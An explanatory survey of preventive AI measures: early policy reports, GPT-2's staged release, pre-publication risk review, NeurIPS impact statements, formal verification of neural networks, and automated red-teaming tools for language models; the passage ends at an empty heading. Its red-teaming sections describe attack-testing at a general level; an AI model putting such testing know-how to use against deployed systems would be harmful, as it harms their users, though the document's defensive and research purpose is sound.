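# Preventive measures for AI: standards, outside verification, vulnerability disclosure, secure hardware and published risk assessments

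## The first lists of measures, 2018 to 2020

Preventive measures for artificial intelligence (AI) are rules and practices meant to prevent harm from AI systems. For example, a developer might ask people to attack its model before release or let an outside body check its safety claims, and a government might require either step. Researchers began compiling lists of these measures in 2018, and companies and legislators still argue over most of the items on those lists.

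A measure is preventive if someone has to carry it out whether or not anything has gone wrong. Liability and punishment come after harm has occurred, when a court works out who caused it and makes them pay damages or punishes them. The distinction is not sharp, since a company that expects to pay damages will take more care beforehand. But liability only works if the victims can find whoever harmed them. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) thought that tracing AI-assisted attacks and penalising the attackers would probably be difficult. They also pointed out that the people who suffer from poor security, such as customers whose data leaks, usually cannot improve the defences themselves.

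A jurisdiction is a state, a union of states or a part of a state that can make binding rules for its own territory. It can adopt most preventive measures alone, because they apply to people and companies within its reach and no foreign government has to agree first. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) mentioned two existing cases. Canada's directive on automated decision-making included impact assessments, and the European Union's data protection regulation imposed penalties on developers that failed to protect privacy. The weak point is that AI development is global while much of the regulation is national, as the paper notes in a footnote. Many later laws concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and each law sets its own threshold for which companies count.

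### Three meanings of "verification"

Computer scientists, auditors and diplomats all talk about verification, and they mean different things by it.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For an image classifier, the proof covers every picture in the range, not just those someone has tested, but it holds only for the property as written and under the proof's assumptions. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues cited a method for checking whether a given region of a neural network's possible inputs contains any adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model err.

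In third-party verification, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer checks the developer's claims. It gathers evidence of how likely a claim is to be true. Brundage and colleagues said in 2020 that they used "verification" in this looser sense, for claims that nobody is likely to establish with certainty. An audit is third-party verification against stated criteria that ends in a signed conclusion, as when an accountant signs off a company's books. Brundage and colleagues also use "auditing" for reviews by a company's own staff. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's.

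Treaty verification means checking whether a state keeps an international agreement. Brundage and colleagues explained in an appendix why this is harder than checking compliance within a country. A government can force a company to comply, but no outside body can force a state, so states rely mostly on reciprocity. A government that breaks an arms control agreement can expect its rivals to build the weapon too. Each government therefore has a reason to suspect the others of cheating, and to cheat first. Brundage and colleagues thought such agreements more likely to hold where the line between banned and permitted weapons is clear, the horror of the weapon outweighs its military value, states can check on one another, and few states need to join. Military AI meets several of these conditions poorly, since the technology is widely available and the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses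 is hard to draw. They saw some hope in hardware, because inspectors can count chips, whereas code is very easy to copy. They also used the phrase "formal verification regimes" for treaties, where "formal" means official and does not refer to proof.

### Practices borrowed from computer security and biology

Few of the measures in the early lists were new. The lists were based on the working assumption that other fields had already faced the problem of technology with both good and bad uses, called "dual use" in the lists, and that AI developers should copy what had worked.

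Red teaming came from computer security and the military. Security experts or members of an organisation deliberately plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's own systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. A "blue team" may defend against them. The exercise shows what a real attack would look like, so the organisation can repair weak points before one happens. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues thought red teaming would be particularly well suited to two kinds of attack involving AI, those on machine-learning models and those that use AI to break into other systems.

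Coordinated disclosure (called "responsible disclosure" in the 2018 paper) also came from computer security. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The finder of a vulnerability tells the affected company privately, agrees with it on how long the repair may take, and publishes afterwards. If the finder published at once, defenders would have zero days to prepare, hence the term "zero-day". Many such schemes also protect the finder from legal action by the company. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from lawsuits or account bans as long as they act within set rules.

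An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred. A vulnerability can exist in a system for years without causing an incident. Usage varies here too, and the definition in the 2020 paper also includes behaviour that could have caused harm.

A risk assessment is a reasoned written judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from a model or a piece of research are. The idea of reviewing risky research came largely from biology. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing together genetic material from different sources. The conference promoted a moratorium on certain experiments and started new work on biological containment. Brundage and colleagues also cited the later dispute over gain-of-function research, in which biologists make organisms more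 dangerous in order to understand threats, as an example of the open debate about publication that AI researchers should have.

Governments had tried to restrict the spread of encryption through export controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states. Like encryption, AI consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have a very wide range of legitimate uses, which makes such controls awkward to apply. The 2018 paper warned that officials might adopt the same controls for AI by default, and advised them to avoid doing so or at least to be very cautious.

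### The 2018 list and its question marks

The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. OpenAI, whose staff included some of the authors, said in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) that the work took almost a year. The report covered deliberate misuse of technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It excluded accidents and the danger that competing groups would neglect safety in a race.

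The authors made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and should avoid impeding research unless the benefit is commensurate.
2. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and approach the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should identify best practices in more mature areas, such as computer security, and import them where they apply.
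4. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion, from civil society to national security experts.

A legislature could not do much with these. The concrete measures follow, under the heading of priority areas for further research, and almost all are phrased as questions.

Red teaming is the exception. Brundage and colleagues state flatly that developers should use it extensively, above all in critical systems, and report that workshop participants considered it clearly valuable. Yet in an appendix they ask whether such exercises can find most of the serious vulnerabilities, or whether an AI system has too many places to attack.

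They asked how far formal verification is possible, and for what kinds of system. Workshop participants were sceptical because modern AI is so complex. People often cannot specify in advance exactly what they want a system to do, so there is nothing precise to prove. The number of states a complex system can be in also grows too fast for a checker to cover. The authors thought components were a better target than whole systems, especially chips, because the hardware industry had used formal methods for decades.

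They asked whether the field should set up its own confidential channels for reporting vulnerabilities. They raised the possibility that a private warning might be pointless if everyone ought to presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure. They also did not know what would count as a "patch" for an AI system.

Software engineers already had programs that test code for common weaknesses, and in a short entry on security tools, the authors asked which equivalents AI developers needed. Their candidates included tools that generate adversarial inputs automatically and tools that detect attempts to copy a model by querying it remotely.

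Secure hardware means chips or devices built to resist tampering and to restrict, record or prove what they do. The workshop discussed a chip from which nobody could copy a trained model without first deleting the original, which would keep the number of copies under control. The same source also lists objections. Secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, the authors knew of none designed for AI, and a manufacturer could itself plant a weakness. Vendors were spread over many countries and it was unclear who would make them comply, so a single jurisdiction would struggle to adopt this measure in full.

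The most contested item was risk assessment before publication. Machine-learning researchers shared nearly everything, often including source code, and the authors asked whether some results, such as work on attacking machine-learning systems, should first be reviewed to decide how much to release. They also asked whether such a review would be premature, before critical systems relied on AI and before anyone knew which research mattered most for security. They worried too that companies would use the risk of misuse as a pretext for commercial secrecy. A softer option was to keep the code private and let customers use the capability through a central service, but some workshop participants regarded the resulting concentration of power as the biggest threat. A year later, OpenAI tried holding back a model, its text generator GPT-2.

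The 2018 report is not quite consistent about these measures. Its chapter on strategy calls vulnerability disclosure and risk assessment before publication "vital" for one of the situations it foresees, yet the report also leaves open whether it is too early for such assessment. The authors admit to many disagreements among themselves, which may explain the inconsistency. The report firmly recommends red teaming but only sets out a research agenda for the other measures, so citing it as a call for secure chips or mandatory review overstates its position.

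### From principles to checkable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues argued that year that such principles are not binding, often do not translate into any obvious action, and leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company is keeping to them. They drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions and engineering practices around the manufacturer rather than on its advertised concern for safety.

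"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to support or refute. A company's promise to follow a specified protocol for handling data can qualify if outsiders are able to check it, but a promise to act in society's interest is too vague. The paper adopted a way of organising the evidence from the nuclear and aviation industries, where engineers break a large claim, such as "this plant is safe", into smaller ones and support each with an explicit argument and test results or design records.

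Competition gave them another reason, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a motive to do the same. That motive weakens if developers can check one another.

The report has ten recommendations under three headings. The institutional mechanisms concern people and their incentives, the software mechanisms concern particular AI systems, and the hardware mechanisms concern computing equipment. Red teaming and secure hardware also appeared in 2018. The largest additions are institutional mechanisms.

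Developers have legitimate secrets, including personal data and models that others could misuse, but secrecy also lets them escape scrutiny. Third-party auditing was meant to address this by giving an auditor privileged access to the private material, so that the auditor could report publicly on whether the developer's claims were accurate. The paper sketched several possible forms, from an independent body with state-backed power to impose sanctions to an internal review with published results. It offered no settled method and did not establish who would pay, so it recommended only a task force to study the options. Later writers sorted audits into levels.

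Bounties pay anyone outside an organisation who finds a fault, whereas a red team draws on the organisation's own resources. Software companies already ran bounty schemes for security bugs, and in 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether vendors would extend them to AI. In 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems too. It concedes that there may be too few skilled hunters to give much assurance, that a badly specified reward can draw effort to the wrong problems, and that some reported faults will have no ready fix.

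Companies have a reason not to publish their AI failures, since they would suffer the embarrassment while others learned from the mistakes. Brundage and colleagues proposed a neutral third party that would collect incident reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups, had started an incident database, but volunteers and contractors were filling it from public sources, so it did not yet cover incidents that companies had kept private.

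For software, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended that standards bodies develop requirements for audit trails, which are logs of how people built and ran a system, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A standard is an agreed, written specification of how to do or measure something, and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. The paper also recommended research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and warned that a misleading explanation could create undeserved trust in the model. It also recommended privacy-preserving machine learning, which covers techniques for training and running models with less exposure of the underlying data. For documentation, it pointed to "model cards", a forerunner of today's system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

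The hardware discussion is more concrete than it had been in 2018. A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer that protects the programs and data inside it even when an intruder controls the rest of the machine. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs, which others can check remotely. Together they might one day guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. Researchers had already trained a small image-recognition network inside an enclave on a general-purpose processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and final accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Those losses are tolerable, but the largest models ran on specialised chips without enclaves, and designers would have to pay for the security features again with each new chip generation. Other researchers had also broken some of the assumptions that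 existing enclaves relied on.

Two further hardware proposals concerned computing power. The first was for laboratories to account for all the computation in a single project, so that an auditor could notice when a company owned far more capacity than it had reported using. The second was for governments to fund academic computing, so that universities could afford to run large models and test claims about them.

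The paper gives three reasons why these measures would fall short. Narrow claims are easier to check than the broad ones people care about, such as whether a system is safe. Claims that could be checked may still go unchecked. And when a check exposes a false claim, the people harmed may lack the power to get anything changed, so the paper concludes that regulation will be necessary. Its recommendations hardly reflect that conclusion. Nine of the ten are addressed to developers, researchers, standards bodies or loose coalitions of them, and the only one addressed directly to government is for research funding. The list describes measures a regulator could require but doesn't specify who would require them.

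### What each measure assumes

Every measure on the two lists depends on some condition that the people adopting it may be unable to guarantee.

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | Who must act | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Release of a system with weaknesses that attackers will find | Developers | The testers think of the attacks that matter |
| Formal verification | Failures on inputs that nobody tested | Researchers and developers | Someone can state the property precisely, and the system is small enough for a proof |
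| Coordinated disclosure | Attacks on a known vulnerability before its repair | Finders and developers | A repair exists, and the developer responds to reports |
| Security tools | Common weaknesses in finished products | Toolmakers and developers | The same weaknesses recur from one system to the next |
| Secure hardware | Theft of models and data, and hidden tampering | Chip makers, and buyers who will pay more | The manufacturer is honest and the design withstands attack |
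| Risk assessment before publication | New capabilities for attackers from open research | Researchers and their institutions | People can foresee misuse, and nobody else soon publishes the same result |
| Third-party auditing | False or unsupported claims by developers | Auditors, developers who grant access, and whoever pays | Agreed criteria exist and the auditors are independent |
| Bias and safety bounties | Faults that insiders overlook | Developers | Enough skilled outsiders take part |
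| Sharing of incidents | Repetition of one company's failure at another | Developers and a neutral collector | Companies will report things that embarrass them |
| Audit trails | Accidents that nobody can reconstruct | Standards bodies and developers | The logs are complete and resist alteration |
| Interpretability | Reliance on a model whose workings nobody understands | Researchers and funders | The explanation matches what the model does |
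| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Exposure of personal data | Developers | Developers have the skill and accept slower or less accurate models |
| Measurement of computing power | Hidden or understated projects | Developers and cloud companies | Different organisations count in the same way |
| Computing power for academics | Claims that only industry can afford to test | Governments | Academics can obtain or rebuild the systems in question |

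## Risk assessment before publishing research, 2019 to 2022

The 2018 proposal to assess the risk of misuse before publishing AI research had its first prominent trial in February 2019, with OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

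At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. The sizes below are in parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training.

| Month in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI released or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
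| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and private access to the two larger models for partners |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

### What OpenAI learned between the stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They sorted potential attackers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones. In the lower two tiers they found some talk of misuse but no working code. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman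 and colleagues attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. OpenAI could not observe the top tier in this way, but knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Outside partners studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news articles the models generated. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that the model could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies.

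OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine messages would produce 50,000 false alarms for every million of them.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after finding "no strong evidence of misuse". We can't tell from this whether the delay helped, because we would expect little misuse if the delay had given people time to prepare, but also if the model had never been very useful to attackers. Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication. They recommended better frameworks for doing so, shared arrangements for outside risk analysis, and more communication between laboratories, since OpenAI had struggled to find out who else was building a similar model.

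### The objections

Some researchers thought OpenAI was withholding the full model for publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those calling it a fear-mongering stunt. The charge was easy to believe because OpenAI had let journalists try the full model while refusing it to academics, though its motives are hard to prove.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without a rigorous risk assessment, and that outsiders could not study those dangers without the model. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". There was no vendor to warn privately, because no company could fix society's susceptibility to fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full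 GPT-2 model.

Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, argued for open science in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's code and check each other's claims, and he worried that other laboratories would follow OpenAI in withholding models. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise if the developer committed to a release date.

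Other people could also build the model themselves. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated the full-size model using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They released their copy in August 2019, partly because they thought such models were the best tools for detecting fake text. Another student, Connor Leahy, trained his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he wrote that his version would have less impact than the original but that releasing it would undermine his message.

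By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model before the students' release. OpenAI's decision therefore seems to have delayed the publication of a full-size model by about six months, and only because several other groups also withheld theirs. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staged release had not been particularly useful for something so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

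The Partnership on AI, the association behind the incident database, tried to turn the precedent into guidance for the whole field. It held a discussion with OpenAI in March 2019, and in June the two began drafting questions for scientists to ask before publishing and frameworks for deciding what to release. Solaiman and colleagues mention staged release and internal review among the options. They also report that some of the Partnership's members were already trying out processes based on the draft. One was the software company Salesforce, which did so when deciding to publish its text generator, CTRL. Salesforce released the full model immediately, so a developer could follow the guidance without withholding anything.

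### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments applied to AI. They identified the factors that determine whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces its misuse on balance. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a researcher could accept that publishing would increase misuse and still have good reason to publish.

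One of their examples is a fraud in which criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. They discuss it mainly to show how hard defence can be, but it can also illustrate the other variables. Suppose researchers have built a model that copies a person's voice from recordings and must decide whether to publish it.

Researchers would first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge even without publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Software vulnerabilities are comparatively easy to find, so attackers often learn little from a published one. Building a voice model takes more expertise. A state's intelligence service could perhaps do it, but most fraudsters could not, and Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

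They exclude the popular argument that some other group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This choice is debatable, because a laboratory that holds back on its own will prevent very little if a rival really is about to publish.

The next factor is the attackers' ability to absorb and apply the research, which depends on whether they read and understand such papers and whether the publication contains everything they need. People gain most if they are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The number of people who can use the research also depends on what the researchers release. A paper about voice cloning would help few fraudsters, whereas a trained model with a simple interface would help many. Knowledge meant for defence can also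 help attackers, for example by showing them how a detector works.

The same two variables apply to defenders. A warning helps them if they didn't know about the danger, but it adds little after a widely reported case of voice fraud. Some defenders are large technology companies whose many AI researchers may well discover the relevant insight without publication.

Publication may also lead more people to work on a solution. The best security argument for releasing the voice model is that more researchers could then use it to build detectors.

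But an effective solution has to exist. A patch usually removes a software flaw completely, and programmers can often write one within weeks. The voice fraud exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection might help, but attackers can train their models to evade it. In tests of Grover, a model for generating fake news, articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them.

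Finally, defenders have to distribute the solution. Many programs receive fixes automatically over the internet, but a detector for fake voices might require someone to monitor telephone calls, which would take considerable computing power and produce many false alarms. Companies could confirm payment orders through a second channel, but each would have to change its own procedures.

For the voice model, most of these answers are reasons not to release the trained version publicly. Publishing a paper without the model would be less risky, and researchers could share the model privately with people working on detection. The framework doesn't assign weights to the variables, so someone with more faith in detectors could reasonably decide to release the model.

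Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse more often exploits social habits of this kind, and that software flaws are therefore a poor model for it. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Zhang had argued almost the reverse, that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. Shevlane and Dafoe responded to this kind of argument by saying that constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information. The Cornell work also gives some reason to doubt Zhang's optimism, because many participants who noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's articles explained them away when the story seemed plausible.

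### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, required authors to add a "broader impact statement" on the possible consequences of their work, good and bad. The conference received over 9,000 submissions that year, so the requirement reached many more researchers than a single laboratory could. The idea came from a 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, who thought it irresponsible that papers mentioned only the benefits.

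Shevlane interviewed one of the organisers for the doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. The previous year's conference had accepted several papers that people later attacked as unethical, including one on generating a picture of someone's face from their voice. The organisers therefore also introduced ethics reviews, in which specialists examined papers that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that a statement did not apply. Reviewers could not reject a paper for a poor statement, but a good one could help a paper that raised ethical concerns.

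Several groups studied the results:

- Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and compared them by subject, location and type of institution. The average statement was about seven sentences long, and about 90% of papers discussed impacts instead of declaring the question inapplicable.
- Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the 2020 statements and grouped them by theme, including how authors expressed the consequences of their work.
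- Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020). Some valued having to reflect. Others called the rule a burden or felt unqualified, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."
- Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2022) analysed 231 statements and all the publicly available ethics reviews after the rules had changed.

The studies describe what authors wrote and how they felt about writing it, but they don't show whether the requirement prevented any misuse. It seems to have kept few papers out of the conference. Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers in 2020, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. In 2021 it rejected one and accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes. Authors often post their papers online before the conference decides, so even a rejection may not keep a result from the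 public.

The organisers dropped the compulsory statement in 2021. They encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, and added ethics guidelines and a checklist on which authors reported whether they had done so. They also recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who could examine any flagged paper, whereas in 2020 ethics reviewers had examined only flagged papers that were likely to be accepted. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, quoted the 2023 checklist, which included a question about negative impacts "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" that authors could answer with yes, no or not applicable. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had by then introduced a requirement for impact statements.

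### From papers to models

Shevlane read the ethics reviews of 14 papers and concluded that the process had mostly become a way to educate researchers. Reviewers typically asked authors to reword their impact statements. He thought this happened because the process was built on peer review. A single paper is often a small step whose effects depend on later work, and the people who apply a method usually didn't invent it. Reviewers had little power beyond accepting or rejecting the paper, and authors had an incentive to avoid controversial subjects in their statements.

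OpenAI kept more control over GPT-3 than over its predecessor, GPT-2, by not publishing the model for others to download. Customers sent it text through an online interface and received the output. OpenAI could therefore judge each application separately and withdraw access if one proved harmful, whereas with GPT-2 it had to judge every possible use before release. Its motive was partly commercial. The high cost of training helped it keep control, since few others could afford to replicate the model. Shevlane also noted that OpenAI did not publish statistics on what people used GPT-3 for, which limited what outsiders could learn.

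*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed combining staged release with outside audits. A neutral board would choose who got early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it for reporting unflattering results. A developer can still lose control of a model. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers of large models increasingly published their risk assessments in system cards, and legislators later made some of these assessments compulsory.

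By Shevlane and Dafoe's variables, the case for review before publication is strongest in biology, because some viruses have no vaccine and a warning cannot produce one. The examples of harm in the 2021 NeurIPS checklist included disinformation, surveillance and the environmental impact of training, but not pathogens. Under the conference's rules up to early 2024, authors were asked to consider harm, but nobody had to approve risky biological work before it appeared online. It is unclear whether any journal or funder required such approval for AI research in 2025 or 2026.

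## Formal proof and security testing tools, 2016 to 2026

Reviewing research before publication works only if people foresee how others might misuse it. Formal verification and automated testing instead examine the AI system itself. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, while automated testing tries many inputs. Researchers have built both kinds of tools for neural networks since at least 2016. By 2026, companies were also using AI systems to look for flaws in ordinary software, and had found far more flaws than anyone had fixed.

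### A proof about a very small network

A neural network consists of units that each do a little arithmetic. A common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Consider a network with one input, x, and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying a thousand values of x would turn up nothing above 1, but would leave gaps between the values. The simplest method of proof works out a lowest and highest value for each part:

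- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, the first unit would have to output 2 while the second output 0, which is impossible because both depend on the same x. The way out is to split the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on:

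- If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both units are on. Then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y is at most 1 for every x in the range, and the claim holds. The second case needs the algebra as well as the split, because intervals alone would only show that y is at most 2.

Each unit can be on or off, so each additional unit can double the number of cases. Ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10^90. Many of these combinations can never occur, but a program may need a lot of computation to rule them out.

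The best programs avoid many splits by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1, and ReLU(x) equals x throughout the range, so the program can show that y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1 without any split. If the lines are too loose, the program splits the problem and tries again on each part.

### What the programs could prove in 2026

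Researchers have compared these programs in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Each problem consists of a network, a statement about its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

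The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 statements and refuting 1,182. That percentage is weak evidence about verification in general, because entrants proposed many of the problems themselves and often filtered out the easiest ones. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it solved almost as many problems.

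The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which let a single pixel vary. Difficulty depends on a network's size, but also on its type and how much of the input can change. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. The α,β-CROWN team had to shrink its image-recognising transformers to around 70,000 parameters to make a usable test. The smallest version of GPT-2, also a transformer, was more than a thousand times larger.

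Some of the problems come from engineering. One long-standing set consists of 45 networks of 300 units each, which compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, so a proof can cover a large region of possible encounters.

For image classifiers, the usual claim is much narrower. A proof shows that one particular picture keeps its label if no colour value changes by more than, say, 2 steps on a scale of 255, and it does not cover new pictures. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove this kind of robustness for 66.0%. Although the network had been trained to be easier to verify, 6.6% of the attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

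The verifiers have bugs too. One unfinished competition entry gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the running network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues would like every verifier to eventually produce a proof that others can check.

### Why nobody can prove "does no harm"

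A statement in the competition sets limits on the numbers going into and out of a network. "Does no harm" can't be written that way, because harm depends on what happens after the output. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse but lead to injury if someone else misreads it. Proving that a chatbot does no harm would require a mathematical description of its readers, what they do next, and which consequences count as harm.

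The competition's closest approach to chatbots is a set of problems in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The network might, for example, recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers collect rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting numbers and try to prove that the small network classifies everything in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model itself or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

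*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to make such proofs about more important things. The method requires a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that can show the system meets the specification within that model. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that AI systems may soon be just as critical, so their standards should be at least as strict. It proposes that developers should have to supply the evidence above some threshold of risk or capability, and argues that this could plausibly be done without making the systems uncompetitive.

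Small versions of this already exist. In another set of competition problems, Ladner and colleagues pair each controller with equations for the machine it controls and a safety limit. The verifier must check every state within set bounds, but these systems have only two to six state variables.

The main objection is that a proof about a model of the world applies to the world only to the extent that the model is accurate. One of the competition's problems, about a controller for a small drone, replaces the equations of flight with a neural network trained to approximate them. A proof of stability then applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves similarly. Showing that a model of human society matches the real one would be far harder.

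A defender of the proposal could reply that nobody needs to verify the whole AI system. If a system writes software, for example, engineers can try to prove that the software is correct without understanding the system. This use seems more promising to me, but it only helps with tasks whose results people can specify precisely.

### Programs that test AI systems

Testing requires less precision than proof, so it works on models of any size. CleverHans, a free software library from 2016, gave researchers standard versions of known attacks on image classifiers. Its main purpose was to make results comparable. If every team writes its own attack program, a model can look robust just because its developers wrote a weak attack.

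Later tools do something similar for language models. NVIDIA's garak sends a model many prompts aimed at known weaknesses, and other programs judge the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT automates parts of a red team's work, including multi-turn conversations. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework in which testers combine a set of tasks, a way of running the model and a scoring rule. In Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, one AI model plays the user in invented situations and another grades the transcripts.

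The score is usually the share of attempts in which the model failed or resisted. It depends on the testers' prompts, the model's setup and the judge, which may miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Two scores are comparable only if all three match.

A model that gives no bad answer in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%, since a model that fails that often would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. At a million requests a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, whereas an attacker will look for whatever the tests left out. In some verification competition problems, the designers demonstrated this deliberately by planting counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding.

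### AI systems that repair software

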